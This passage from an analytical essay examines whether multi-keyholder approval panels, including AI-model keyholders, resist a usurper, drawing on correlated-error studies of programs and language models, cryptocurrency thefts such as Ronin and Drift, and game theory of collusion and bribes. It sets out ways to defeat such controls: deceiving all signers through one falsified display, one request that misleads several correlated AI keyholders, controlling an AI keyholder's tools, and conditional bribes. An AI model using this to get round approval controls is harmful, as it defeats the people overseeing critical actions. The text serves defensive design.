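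Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

The programmers made these mistakes without coordinating. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the first analysis, every shared fault involved both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the students. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

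This also applies to a panel. Seven honest keyholders from seven organisations might all misread the same complicated request without anyone pressuring them, so the request itself can be the common cause.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had studied only one small program and didn't know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded that voting might help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but didn't claim it was useless.

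Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 attempts with different agents, models and programming languages, 48 passed the entrance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the agent or the language didn't eliminate these shared failures. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

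Voting still helped a good deal. When the researchers formed every possible trio and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed 419. Voting removed the errors that only one program in a trio made, and the 419 remaining failures were tests on which at least two of the three programs were wrong.

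### Four keys in one company

In March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from the Ronin bridge. The bridge moved cryptocurrency in and out of the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators each held their own key, and any withdrawal needed five signatures, so in theory a thief had to corrupt five validators.

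*Back to Building*, Ronin's postmortem, describes how an attacker obtained signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators after compromising one employee of Sky Mavis, the company that created Ronin. The employee's access let the attacker into the company's systems, and Sky Mavis ran four of the validators. The fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the game Axie Infinity. In November 2021 Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions for it, to cope with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could still get Axie DAO's signature through Sky Mavis's systems.

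The theft went unnoticed for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the company found out only when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The postmortem mentions no insider who knowingly helped, so the attackers apparently recruited no one. It repeats the FBI's attribution of the attack to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

The bridge met a diversity rule of sorts, because no company ran five validators. But an old permission let one organisation act for another, so the two behaved as one. Anyone who counted the organisations without checking for such permissions would have got the wrong answer.

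Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight of nine signatures (Fortune, 2022). Under that rule the thieves would have needed three more validators, but any two validators could also have blocked withdrawals. The company also aimed to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators protects the money only to the extent that other organisations run them on their own systems.

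A second cryptocurrency project, Multichain, had divided its keys among several servers that signed jointly, but all of them ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that Chinese police detained him on 21 May 2023 and confiscated his devices. According to The Block, the people who normally signed transactions then lost their access too. His detention was therefore enough to block the system, regardless of the signing threshold.

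### Models from different companies

If some members of the panel are AI models, taking them from different vendors, as deVadoss and Artzt recommend, protects less against shared errors than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models, on questions with three wrong options each, they agreed 60% of the time, against a third by chance. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

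Later measurements of AI judges, which choose the better of two answers, show a similar pattern. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies correlate at 0.42 on one test, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models alone. The correlation is only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, so errors differ more by type of model than by company.

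*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) converts such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions, which is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) for *n* opinions whose errors correlate at *r*. Thirty answers from different small models, with a correlation of 0.591, are equivalent to 30 / 18.1, or about 1.65, independent ones. Adding more such models could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.591, or about 1.7.

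A majority can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Some pairs of models are less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model correlate at 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of a cluster of other models correlate at 0.90 on average. A company that wants independent AI keyholders therefore has to measure how strongly errors correlate between the specific models it plans to use, on the kind of request they will judge.

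All of these are honest mistakes, but a usurper could exploit them. If a decision takes three votes from four models and one clever request deceives three of them, he needs no help from any of the vendors. Human keyholders may be less likely to make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But those forecasters presumably didn't share an employer or a line manager, as keyholders may.

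### Causes that reach several people

People on a panel can have many things in common, and some of them give a usurper a way to reach several members with one effort:

- An employer can dismiss or reassign everyone who works for it.
- A line manager reaches fewer people, but decides their promotions and hears their complaints.
- Software that several members use to approve requests can be changed in one place.
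- A recruiter whom several members trust, such as a former colleague, can approach each of them in turn with a story that has already worked.
- A court or police force can order everyone in its jurisdiction to sign, or seize their keys.

Members can also win one another over once the first has agreed, but that is a chain of causes and needs a different model.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) offers a way to count such causes. It looks for the smallest set of shared root causes that together cover enough votes to decide the outcome, without assuming that the causes are independent of each other. This is the search for the smallest sufficient group again, with causes in place of people. Suppose the panel looks like this:

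| Keyholder | Employer | Approval software |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | AI company | X |
| Ben | AI company | Y |
| Cara | AI company | Z |
| Dan | Audit firm | X |
| Eve | Audit firm | Y |
| Fay | University | X |
| Gus | University | Y |

No employer or program covers four members, so the count is two. Twelve of the fifteen possible pairs are enough, such as the AI company and program X, or programs X and Y. A usurper who runs the AI company and can make Ann, Ben and Cara obey could instead recruit just one of the other four, even though the written rule still requires four of seven. If Dan also worked for the company, the count would be one.

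### What variety can and can't do

A diversity requirement limits how many keyholders any one cause, such as a shared employer, can corrupt. For a 4-of-7 key the limit is three, which is too few to use the key or to block its use. For a panel of seven that needs Byzantine agreement, the limit is two.

These limits set a minimum number of employers, regardless of the panel's size. A key that withstands *f* corrupt keyholders out of 2*f* + 1 needs at least three employers, since two employers with *f* keyholders each leave one seat over. Byzantine agreement among 3*f* + 1 members needs at least four. If a panel of a hundred is drawn from three employers, one corrupt employer can prevent agreement, as one traitor can among three generals, unless messages are signed and arrive on time.

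The differences between keyholders also have to be substantial. In a follow-up to the experiment with the 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures. By analogy, moving three keyholders into separate departments of one company adds little protection if the chief executive can still dismiss all three.

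Variety among keyholders is a disadvantage when one corrupt member is enough to do harm. Traditional Byzantine systems run different software on each machine so that the machines are unlikely to all fail together. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Confidentiality* (Yin, Venkataramani and colleagues) points out that this makes it more likely that at least one machine has a flaw an attacker can use, and one is enough to leak a secret they all hold. If each of seven keyholders has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 30%. If they were always corrupted together, it would be 5%. A panel whose members all read secret documents should therefore be smaller or more alike than a panel that only signs orders, or its members should see less of the secret material.

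Outsiders may also be weaker keyholders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mixing leading models with open-weight ones added independent evidence but didn't always give the most accurate vote. An academic on the panel may be free of the company's influence but understand the requests less well than its engineers do, or have a less secure laptop.

### Measuring independence

Checking keyholders two at a time won't settle whether a group is independent. Suppose each of three keyholders would help a usurper with probability one half. In one case the number who would help is always even (zero or two), and in another it is always odd (one or three), with every allowed combination equally likely. In both cases, any two given keyholders would both help a quarter of the time, so studying pairs can't distinguish the cases. But all three would help a quarter of the time in the second case and never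 in the first.

Chen proves this in general for three or more parties and finds a gap in practice. All 67 AI models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pair of AI models predicted 2.3%. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The form of the test matters too. Chen's models answered 79 science questions twice. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that none of them got right.

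For people, the difficulty is mostly a lack of data. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. The panel's figure of 1 in 5,000 is less extreme than the rates they discuss. Still, if it were a yearly rate, confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 years of combined experience with such panels, without a single case of four corrupt members. Even that record would leave out any conspiracies that had stayed secret.

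An organisation can still look for specific links between keyholders. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make their components different. They work out how several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. For a panel, that means listing who employs each member, who maintains their devices, which courts can compel them and who may sign on their behalf, and updating the list whenever any of this changes. Such a search at Sky Mavis in January 2022 could have found the permission that Axie DAO had forgotten.

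## Does a deceived keyholder count as a corrupted one?

Keyholders often share the information they act on, which a list of their employers, devices and permissions leaves out. Seven people with seven employers may all learn what an order does from the same screen. Suppose the panel's screen describes order 12 as a maintenance update, but the order hands command of the automated force to the usurper. Four members read the description, see nothing wrong and sign.

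Under the formal models, all four members are honest because they followed the procedure. The panel has no corrupted members, so the corruption bound holds. The theorem holds too, because it took four shares to produce the signature. Yet the usurper got his order without recruiting anyone, because the four members agreed on something false, like processors that all read the same faulty radar.

A designer can count deceived keyholders as corrupted, since the model allows any behaviour from any cause. A 4-of-7 key then withstands three deceived members but not four, and it also fails if the usurper deceives three and bribes one. But the assumption that at most three members are corrupted becomes much harder to believe. A background check may show that a keyholder is loyal and free of debt, but it reveals little about whether she would see through a convincing lie. A single false screen can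 also deceive all seven members at once.

The difference between a deceived keyholder and a recruit still matters after the order goes through. Unlike a recruit, who has reasons to hide what happened, a deceived keyholder has strong reason to report it once she finds out, and she may refuse the usurper's next request.

Deception can also block an action. If the panel has to sign an order to shut down a force that the usurper already commands, he can persuade four members that the order is a forgery. They will refuse to sign, as honest members should when an order is forged.

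### Two thefts

On 1 April 2026, thieves robbed Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. The company first estimated the loss at about $280 million, then published an itemised list totalling about $295.7 million. Any two members of a five-person council could change the platform's settings. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, the thieves got two members to sign away control of the platform in advance without realising it. The approvals took effect immediately when the thieves later used them. One analysis quoted by The Hacker News (2026) found that the thieves emptied the main vaults within ten seconds.

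Drift said that the thieves hadn't exploited a flaw in its programs and that it had found no evidence of stolen keys. It blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". A misrepresented approval comes from a keyholder who has been misled, but an unauthorised one might come from an intruder on her device. Drift called deception only "likely" in its first statement, according to The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* (2026).

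There is better evidence for the months of preparation. The Record's *It reads like a spy novel* (2026) summarises Drift's investigation, which found that people posing as a trading firm had befriended Drift's staff at conferences over about six months and deposited $1 million of their own money. It also found two ways they might have infected staff devices. Crowell & Moring and the TRM Labs analysts quoted by The Hacker News both treat it as fact that the two signers were deceived. Drift's wording is more cautious and seems the safer guide to exactly how the approvals came about.

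Michael Barnhart, who investigates North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told The Record that people close to the case think two of the three go-betweens who met Drift's staff didn't know what they were part of. Deception can therefore reduce the number of knowing helpers a usurper needs outside the panel as well as on it.

In April, Drift linked the theft to a North Korean group that investigators call UNC4736. By June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" it to a different North Korean group, UNC6862. This change is a reason to be careful with early accounts.

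In the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, the false information came through a supplier. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and dates it to about 21 February 2025. Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* reports that hackers compromised one of Bybit's suppliers and altered the destination of a transfer, so that Bybit itself sent them the money. According to BeInCrypto, Safe Wallet, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, confirmed a breach of its systems but said that the programs holding the funds were secure. Some critics found this statement too vague.

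In DL News' *North Korea behind $286m Drift Protocol hack, investigators say*, the security firm Cyvers traces both thefts to "signers unknowingly approving malicious transactions". No Bybit employee appears in these accounts as a knowing accomplice. Bybit has since sued North Korea and won an order freezing some of the stolen assets (Bybit, 2026). The court found, in a preliminary finding, that Bybit was likely to succeed.

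The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) describes how Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 30 October 2026, surpassing Bybit's loss as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance's preliminary investigation found no evidence of leaked keys and suggests that the attacker used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals. If that is right, a machine that followed its instructions correctly probably accepted the false requests.

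### A rule that each member checks

Research on Byzantine protocols offers a partial answer. The usual guarantee is that if all honest members begin with the same proposal, they will adopt it. If they begin with different proposals, the group may settle on one that came from a corrupted member. In *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (2001), Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues added a condition called *external validity*, under which honest members can decide only on a proposal that passes a test all members know in advance. Each proposal comes with the evidence needed to apply the test.

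The panel's rule against deploying the force inside the country without a court's signature can serve as such a test. Each member's own device checks the signature before she votes, so the usurper no longer gains anything by misdescribing the order. A member who votes without this check isn't following the procedure, so she counts as corrupted in the model.

But the rule protects only against lies about what it tests. Drift's software checked for two council members' signatures and found them. It did not test whether the members meant to give the platform away. A better rule might have refused any change of control that the whole council hadn't discussed, but software can't easily check that, so the rule would need to require something it can check, such as a signed confirmation from every member.

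An approval should also expire. The Drift thieves could collect and keep signatures because those signatures stayed valid indefinitely, whereas ordinary ones on the same network expire after about 90 seconds. If a panel numbers its orders, as Castro and Liskov's protocol does, each approval can include the order's number and an expiry time.

Even a sensible rule can fail when it relies on false information. Drift's software accepted assets as security for withdrawals based on their market price. After taking control, the thieves created a worthless token, traded it among themselves to give it a price, and offered it as security. According to TRM Labs, the system treated it as worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

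Seventeen days after the Drift theft, thieves took about $292 million from another project, Kelp DAO. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) explains that Kelp had chosen to require only one outside verifier to confirm that assets on one network backed the tokens it issued on another. The thieves got that verifier to confirm a false message, and Kelp's system released the tokens. If Kelp had required several verifiers that checked the assets independently, the thieves would have had to mislead more than one.

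### Counting people and counting sources

Assessing a safeguard therefore requires counting both the people who must knowingly agree and the separate sources of information that the usurper must falsify.

On the panel described earlier, Ann, Dan and Fay use approval program X, Ben, Eve and Gus use program Y, and Cara uses program Z. Suppose members know only what their programs tell them about an order, and believe it. If the threshold is four approvals, a usurper who falsifies program X gets three and needs one recruit. If he falsifies both X and Y, he needs none. The table shows how many recruits he needs after falsifying the most useful programs.

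| Approvals required | Recruits if every program tells the truth | Recruits if one program is false | Recruits if two programs are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from four to six means the usurper must recruit two more keyholders if he can falsify at most one program, but it makes no difference if he can falsify two. Crowell & Moring recommends requiring a majority, such as three of five. Drift would then have needed one more approval, but the extra signer would have helped only if the thieves couldn't mislead her in the same way.

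Programs X, Y and Z count as three sources only if they get their information about an order separately. If all three copy its description from one company database, a usurper who can edit that database doesn't need to recruit anyone, however high the threshold is. The same is true if one engineer writes the description and everyone else repeats it.

The two counts also can't simply be added together. Suppose the threshold is four. If changing program X takes a willing administrator, she is a recruit, and the usurper needs two people. If he can break into the program from outside, he needs only one. A usurper who runs the company may not have to break into anything, because members expect him to explain why the company needs a restricted model, and he can lie about the reason. The panel then needs a source that he doesn't control, such as a direct line to the customer or court that he claims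 is asking for the model.

AI keyholders depend even more on their sources. A person who doubts a message can telephone the court, but an AI model can check it only with the tools it is given. If the usurper controls those tools, he controls all the model's information about the request.

### Separate displays, plain words and delay

A second display means the usurper has to falsify two displays instead of one. Drift's relaunch plans require every signer to use a device reserved for signing and to check, outside the main signing program, what a transaction does. This costs time and money on every approval, and if the order concerns a secret model, it creates another place from which the secret could leak. The protection is weaker if both displays come from one supplier or read from the same database. It also fades if the displays often disagree for harmless reasons, because members will learn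 to ignore the differences.

Drift also plans to keep the signers' identities on a need-to-know basis. An attacker can't spend six months befriending a keyholder without knowing who she is. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the signers share an employer or a line manager, so someone trustworthy has to keep a list of the signers and check it for them. A usurper inside the organisation may still be able to read that list.

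A second display is of little use if members can't understand what it shows. Few people can read a raw transaction, so each order should come with a sentence such as "This gives Gus permanent control of all seven seats." But whoever or whatever writes that sentence becomes another source the usurper can falsify. Each member's device can avoid this by producing the sentence from the order itself, provided that the devices don't all run the same translation program.

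Exact translation works best for a short list of standard orders, each with fixed wording. This makes the panel less flexible, because anything unusual has to go through a slower review. The method suits an order to release a model's weights to particular chips, since the sentence can name the chips, but not a change to a model's training data, whose effects are too hard to predict.

Delay helps by bringing in the members who didn't sign. Crowell & Moring suggests waiting 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. Without a delay, a false order passes as soon as four of the seven members fail to notice anything wrong. With a delay, an alert to everyone and a rule that any member can stop the order, the usurper has to fool all seven. Suppose that each member sees the order and has the same independent chance of noticing the lie:

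| Chance that each member notices | False order passes with 4 of 7 approvals | False order passes if any member can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 92.9% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.8% |

These chances are invented, and they depend on each member having some way to notice the deception. If all seven see the same flawless fake on their screens, the chance of noticing is zero and the delay achieves nothing. The alert therefore has to reach members through a different channel from the original request, and its description of the order has to come from a different source.

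If any member can stop an order, one corrupt member can block everything. As a compromise, an objection could require the members to investigate the complaint and then vote again. Blocking an order would still take four members, but if the investigation relies on the same false source, the order will pass the second time.

Delay can also do harm in emergencies. Three days after the Kelp theft, the security council of Arbitrum, the network that held some of the stolen money, moved about $71 million of it out of the thieves' reach. The council needs only nine of its twelve keys to make such a change, and it gave users no advance notice. If it had been required to announce the move a day ahead, the thieves could have taken the money elsewhere first.

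A panel can exempt urgent protective orders from the delay, but a usurper will try to pass off his order as one. The exemption is safer if it covers only a few actions that members' devices can recognise, such as freezing an account or suspending a model, and if an order to shorten the delay must always wait out the full delay. According to TRM Labs, Drift's council had switched to an arrangement with no delay, which removed the platform's final safeguard.

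## Does a fixed threshold hold when keyholders watch one another?

A keyholder may approve an order because she has been deceived about what it does, but one who understands it may still approve it if she thinks enough of her colleagues will. The theorems cover both cases as long as no more than *f* members are corrupted, but a designer has to choose *f* in advance. If a keyholder would refuse to act alone but would join a group of three, a background check can't classify her as honest or corrupt, because that depends on the other six keyholders.

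Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the parties motives instead of labelling them good or bad.

### Why nobody wants to send a share

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, applied this idea to Shamir's scheme. They assumed that each keyholder wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants few others to learn it.

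Suppose the holders of a 3-of-5 key agree to send one another their shares at the same moment. Ann will learn the secret if at least two others send theirs, whether or not she sends her own, so sending can only help the others. If exactly two others send and she doesn't, she learns the secret and those two don't. Withholding is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better. The others can reason the same way, so nobody sends a share.

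*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem using heirs who each hold a share of the secret location of a pot of gold. Each heir hopes to hear enough of the others' shares to find the gold without revealing their own.

Repeating the exchange doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send a share in that round, so nobody can lose anything by withholding a share in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that no procedure with a known maximum length works. Their solution is to hide which round will reveal the secret. In a simplified version for three keyholders, each tosses a coin and sends her share only if it lands heads, and then everyone reveals their tosses. If someone tossed heads and sent nothing, the others stop for good. If nobody cheated but the secret hasn't come out, the dealer issues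 new shares and they try again.

A player who cheats after tossing heads learns the secret alone only if both the others also tossed heads, which has a probability of one quarter. Otherwise they catch her and nobody learns it. If the secret is worth 1 to her when everyone knows it and nothing when nobody does, she gains by cheating only if knowing it alone is worth more than 4. If knowing it alone is worth 10, the keyholders can use coins that land heads 30% of the time. Cheating then succeeds with probability 0.09, for an expected gain of 0.9, which is less than the 1 she gets by being honest. The full protocol also links the coins so that nobody can learn the secret when exactly two land heads, because in the simple version the third player would then know it and have no reason to continue.

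Gordon and Katz (2006) later showed, in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, that two players can do this, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible, and that the dealer doesn't have to stay involved. Choosing the right coin still requires knowing how much each person values the secret, which is rarely public. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that two parties can't avoid this requirement, although larger groups can.

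The effect on a usurper depends on what the key does. If the key decrypts a model that one conspirator could sell, his recruits have a reason to withhold their shares from one another. If it signs an order, a recruit gains little by being the only one who hasn't signed, because the order gives no one a secret to keep.

### Members who are neither honest nor corrupt

Students in a dormitory might agree to back up one another's computers, but each would like her own files stored without giving up disk space for anyone else's. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, pointed out that assuming a limit on the number of faulty members makes little sense here, because every member may gain by breaking the rules.

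The BAR model has three kinds of member. *Byzantine* members may do anything, *altruistic* members follow the rules even when they could gain by cheating, and *rational* members cheat only if they gain by it. The protocols in the paper don't rely on any altruists. They remove the gain from cheating by letting members refuse service to anyone who fails to send an expected message and impose extra work on anyone who is late.

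The design needs a slightly larger group than Castro and Liskov's protocol to tolerate the same number of Byzantine members. At most (*n* − 2)/3 of its *n* members can be Byzantine, but all the others may be selfish. A group of seven can therefore include only one Byzantine member, compared with two in Castro and Liskov's protocol.

The model doesn't solve the problem of a conspiracy. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members don't collude, and count any who do as Byzantine. Four keyholders who sell their approvals together therefore count as four Byzantine members, well over the limit. They also assume that rational members will follow the rules if doing so is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to break them. A panel can satisfy that condition and still be in danger, because obeying the usurper may also be an equilibrium.

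### A game for seven keyholders

Suppose a usurper who is not on the panel needs approval from four of its seven members, and each member decides privately whether to join him. If the seizure succeeds, those who joined gain *B* and those who refused lose *L*. If it fails, those who joined lose *F* and the others are unaffected.

Ann's decision depends on *k*, the number of the other six who join. If four or more join, the seizure succeeds whatever she does, and joining gives her *B* instead of a loss of *L*. If exactly three join, her approval decides the matter and she gets *B* instead of nothing. If two or fewer join, the seizure fails and joining costs her *F*. She therefore does better by joining when

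P(*k* ≥ 4)(*B* + *L*) + P(*k* = 3)*B* > P(*k* ≤ 2)*F*

where P is the probability she gives to each case.

Let *B* be 2, *L* be 3 and *F* be 10. If nobody else joins, Ann loses 10 by joining, so "nobody joins" is stable. If everyone else joins, she gains 2 by joining and loses 3 by refusing, so "everybody joins" is also stable. The same seven people, with the same characters and debts, could end up in either situation.

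Ann's decision depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose she thinks each of them will join independently with the same probability. If that probability is 54%, there is a 42% chance that at least four join, a 31% chance that exactly three do and a 27% chance that fewer do. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, at about 2.7. She should refuse if the probability is lower and join if it is higher.

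Harsher punishment raises this tipping point, but only slowly. Doubling *F* to 20 raises the tipping point to 61%, and making *F* ten times larger raises it to 74%. "Everybody joins" remains stable at any *F*, because in this game only failed conspirators are punished.

Fear can have the same effect as greed. Suppose that even those who joined the seizure would lose 1 if it succeeded, so that *B* is −1, while those who refused would still lose 3. All seven would prefer it to fail. Yet if Ann thinks that each of the others is more than about 66% likely to join, she should join too, to avoid the larger loss if the seizure succeeds without her.

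A few people whose decisions are certain can change the outcome considerably. The table gives the tipping point in the original game for undecided members who know that some colleagues will certainly join or certainly refuse.

| Number of colleagues whose choice is certain | Tipping point if they will join | Tipping point if they will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 54% |
| 1 | 44% | 63% |
| 2 | 29% | 76% |
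| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | The usurper already has enough | The seizure can't succeed |

In the BAR model's terms, the members who will certainly refuse are altruists. Four of them protect the panel whatever the other three expect, and two make the usurper's task much harder if their colleagues know about them. If the others don't know, the two still withhold their own approvals but don't discourage anyone else from approving.

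*TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) analyses a similar game among cloud companies that could collude to extract secrets from protected hardware. "Nobody joins" is always stable, while "everybody joins" is stable only if the prize is large enough compared with the risk of getting caught. If four companies must collude and each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the prize must be at least 0.91 times one company's penalty for "everybody joins" to be stable. These companies may be punished even after they succeed, whereas conspirators on the panel are punished only if they fail. Punishment after success works for companies under a legal system that survives the theft, but a usurper who takes over the state may also take over the courts.

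Shamis and colleagues also show that the cheapest group to corrupt consists of the members with the least to lose. On a panel that needs four approvals, heavier penalties for the three members with the most to lose wouldn't deter that group.

### People who change sides together

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example in which each person chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two people choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. When everyone chooses 0, nobody gains by switching alone, but any pair gains by switching together.

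Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, therefore defined a stronger kind of equilibrium that holds against colluders. It is *resilient* to groups of a given size if no such group can benefit even one of its members by changing strategy. The definition rules out a gain to even one member because a member who gains a lot might threaten or pay the others to join in.

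By this definition, "nobody joins" is resilient to groups of three on the panel, whose members would each lose 10, but not to groups of four, whose members would each gain 2. The threshold is the size of the smallest group that profits by acting together, but only if its members can trust one another to go through with it. Otherwise, each must again guess what the others will do.

"Everybody joins" can also break down when members change course together. If they join only out of fear, with *B* at −1, nobody gains by leaving alone, but any four who leave together stop the seizure and avoid the loss. Honest keyholders therefore benefit from a private channel to one another that the usurper doesn't control, though four members who want to help him could also use it to make plans.

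The definition also has to allow for people whose motives nobody predicted. Halpern describes a negotiation in which everyone gets 2 if all stay at the table. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who stay behind get nothing. No group gains by leaving, but one person who leaves for her own reasons reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to nothing. An equilibrium is *immune* to a given number of such people if they can't make the others worse off. A conspiracy of exactly four has the same weakness as the negotiation, because if one member backs out, the other three face punishment. The usurper can guard against this by recruiting five or six.

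Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, calculated how many colluders and unpredictable members a group can withstand when its members must message one another instead of relying on a trusted go-between. With no further assumptions, the group must be more than three times as large as the total number of colluders and unpredictable members. Seven members can therefore withstand two, the same number as in Byzantine agreement without signatures. If everyone has verifiable signing keys and the group accepts a tiny chance to profit from cheating, the group only has to be larger than that total, so seven members can withstand six.

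The result is only that members who talk among themselves can do as well as they would with an honest go-between, not that a panel can withstand six conspirators. If four members could gain by seizing power with a go-between present, they still can without one. According to *STAKE* (2026), researchers have also shown that such equilibria are impossible in general for replicated services, the type of system that Castro and Liskov built.

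### Bribes that may never have to be paid

If a keyholder's choice depends on what she expects the others to do, a usurper can use a promise to try to change her expectations or make them irrelevant. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that costs the briber nothing if it succeeds. People vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who sides with the majority earns a reward, say 10. To get a false statement accepted, the briber promises 11 to everyone who votes "true", to be paid only if "true" loses.

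| Your vote | Payoff if the majority votes "false" | Payoff if the majority votes "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 10 | 0 |
| "True" | 11, from the briber | 10 |

Voting "true" pays more in both columns, even for someone who is sure the attack will fail. If everyone votes for the option that pays more, "true" wins and the briber owes nothing.

The usurper could offer the panel similar insurance, promising 11 to everyone who joins if the seizure fails. A failed conspirator would lose 10 and receive 11, so whatever the others did, joining would be better than refusing. The seizure fails only if at most three members join, so the usurper could never owe more than 33. If all seven believed him, he would owe nothing.

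But this payment falls due when the usurper has failed and may be in prison with his accounts frozen. Money also can't easily make up for the years in prison that a failed conspirator might face. Buterin's briber has to make his promise credible, for example through a program that holds the money, a trusted third party or his own reputation. If keyholders think there is an even chance that the usurper will pay, the promise is worth 5.5 to them and their expected loss falls from 10 to 4.5. The tipping point then falls from 54% to 46%, which helps him, but each keyholder's choice still depends on what they expect the others to do.

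In cryptocurrency systems, a program can hold a bribe and pay it out automatically, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the briber. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) reports that such programs are cheap to run on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. The program needs proof of what each person did, which a public record of votes provides. But a panel's approvals may be visible only to its members, and a program can't easily check whether a coup has failed.

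A usurper would more naturally offer a reward after success, such as a post in the new government. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares the two ways of paying bribes in systems that run on deposits of cryptocurrency. If the bribe depends on the attack's success, universal honesty and universal bribery are both stable, as in the panel's game. If the briber pays for each dishonest act whether or not the attack succeeds, universal honesty is no longer stable.

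Confiscating cheats' deposits can make honesty stable again, and Buterin likewise notes that a bribe must then exceed the deposit. But Karakostas and colleagues find that a state in which everyone is bribed can also remain stable. The more the attack reduces the currency's value, the less the briber has to pay to maintain that state, because people have less reason to protect a deposit that will soon be worthless. A keyholder's pension is a similar deposit if it comes from a company that the usurper is about to control.

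A reward promised for after success also works only if the recruit believes she will receive it. In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026), bribes count only if the briber pays them before the recipient acts. A recruit who helps to overthrow the courts will have nowhere to sue for her reward. If she ignores the promise, *B* falls to 0 and the tipping point rises from 54% to 61%. The threat against those who refuse may be easier to believe, because a new ruler has his own reasons to punish them.

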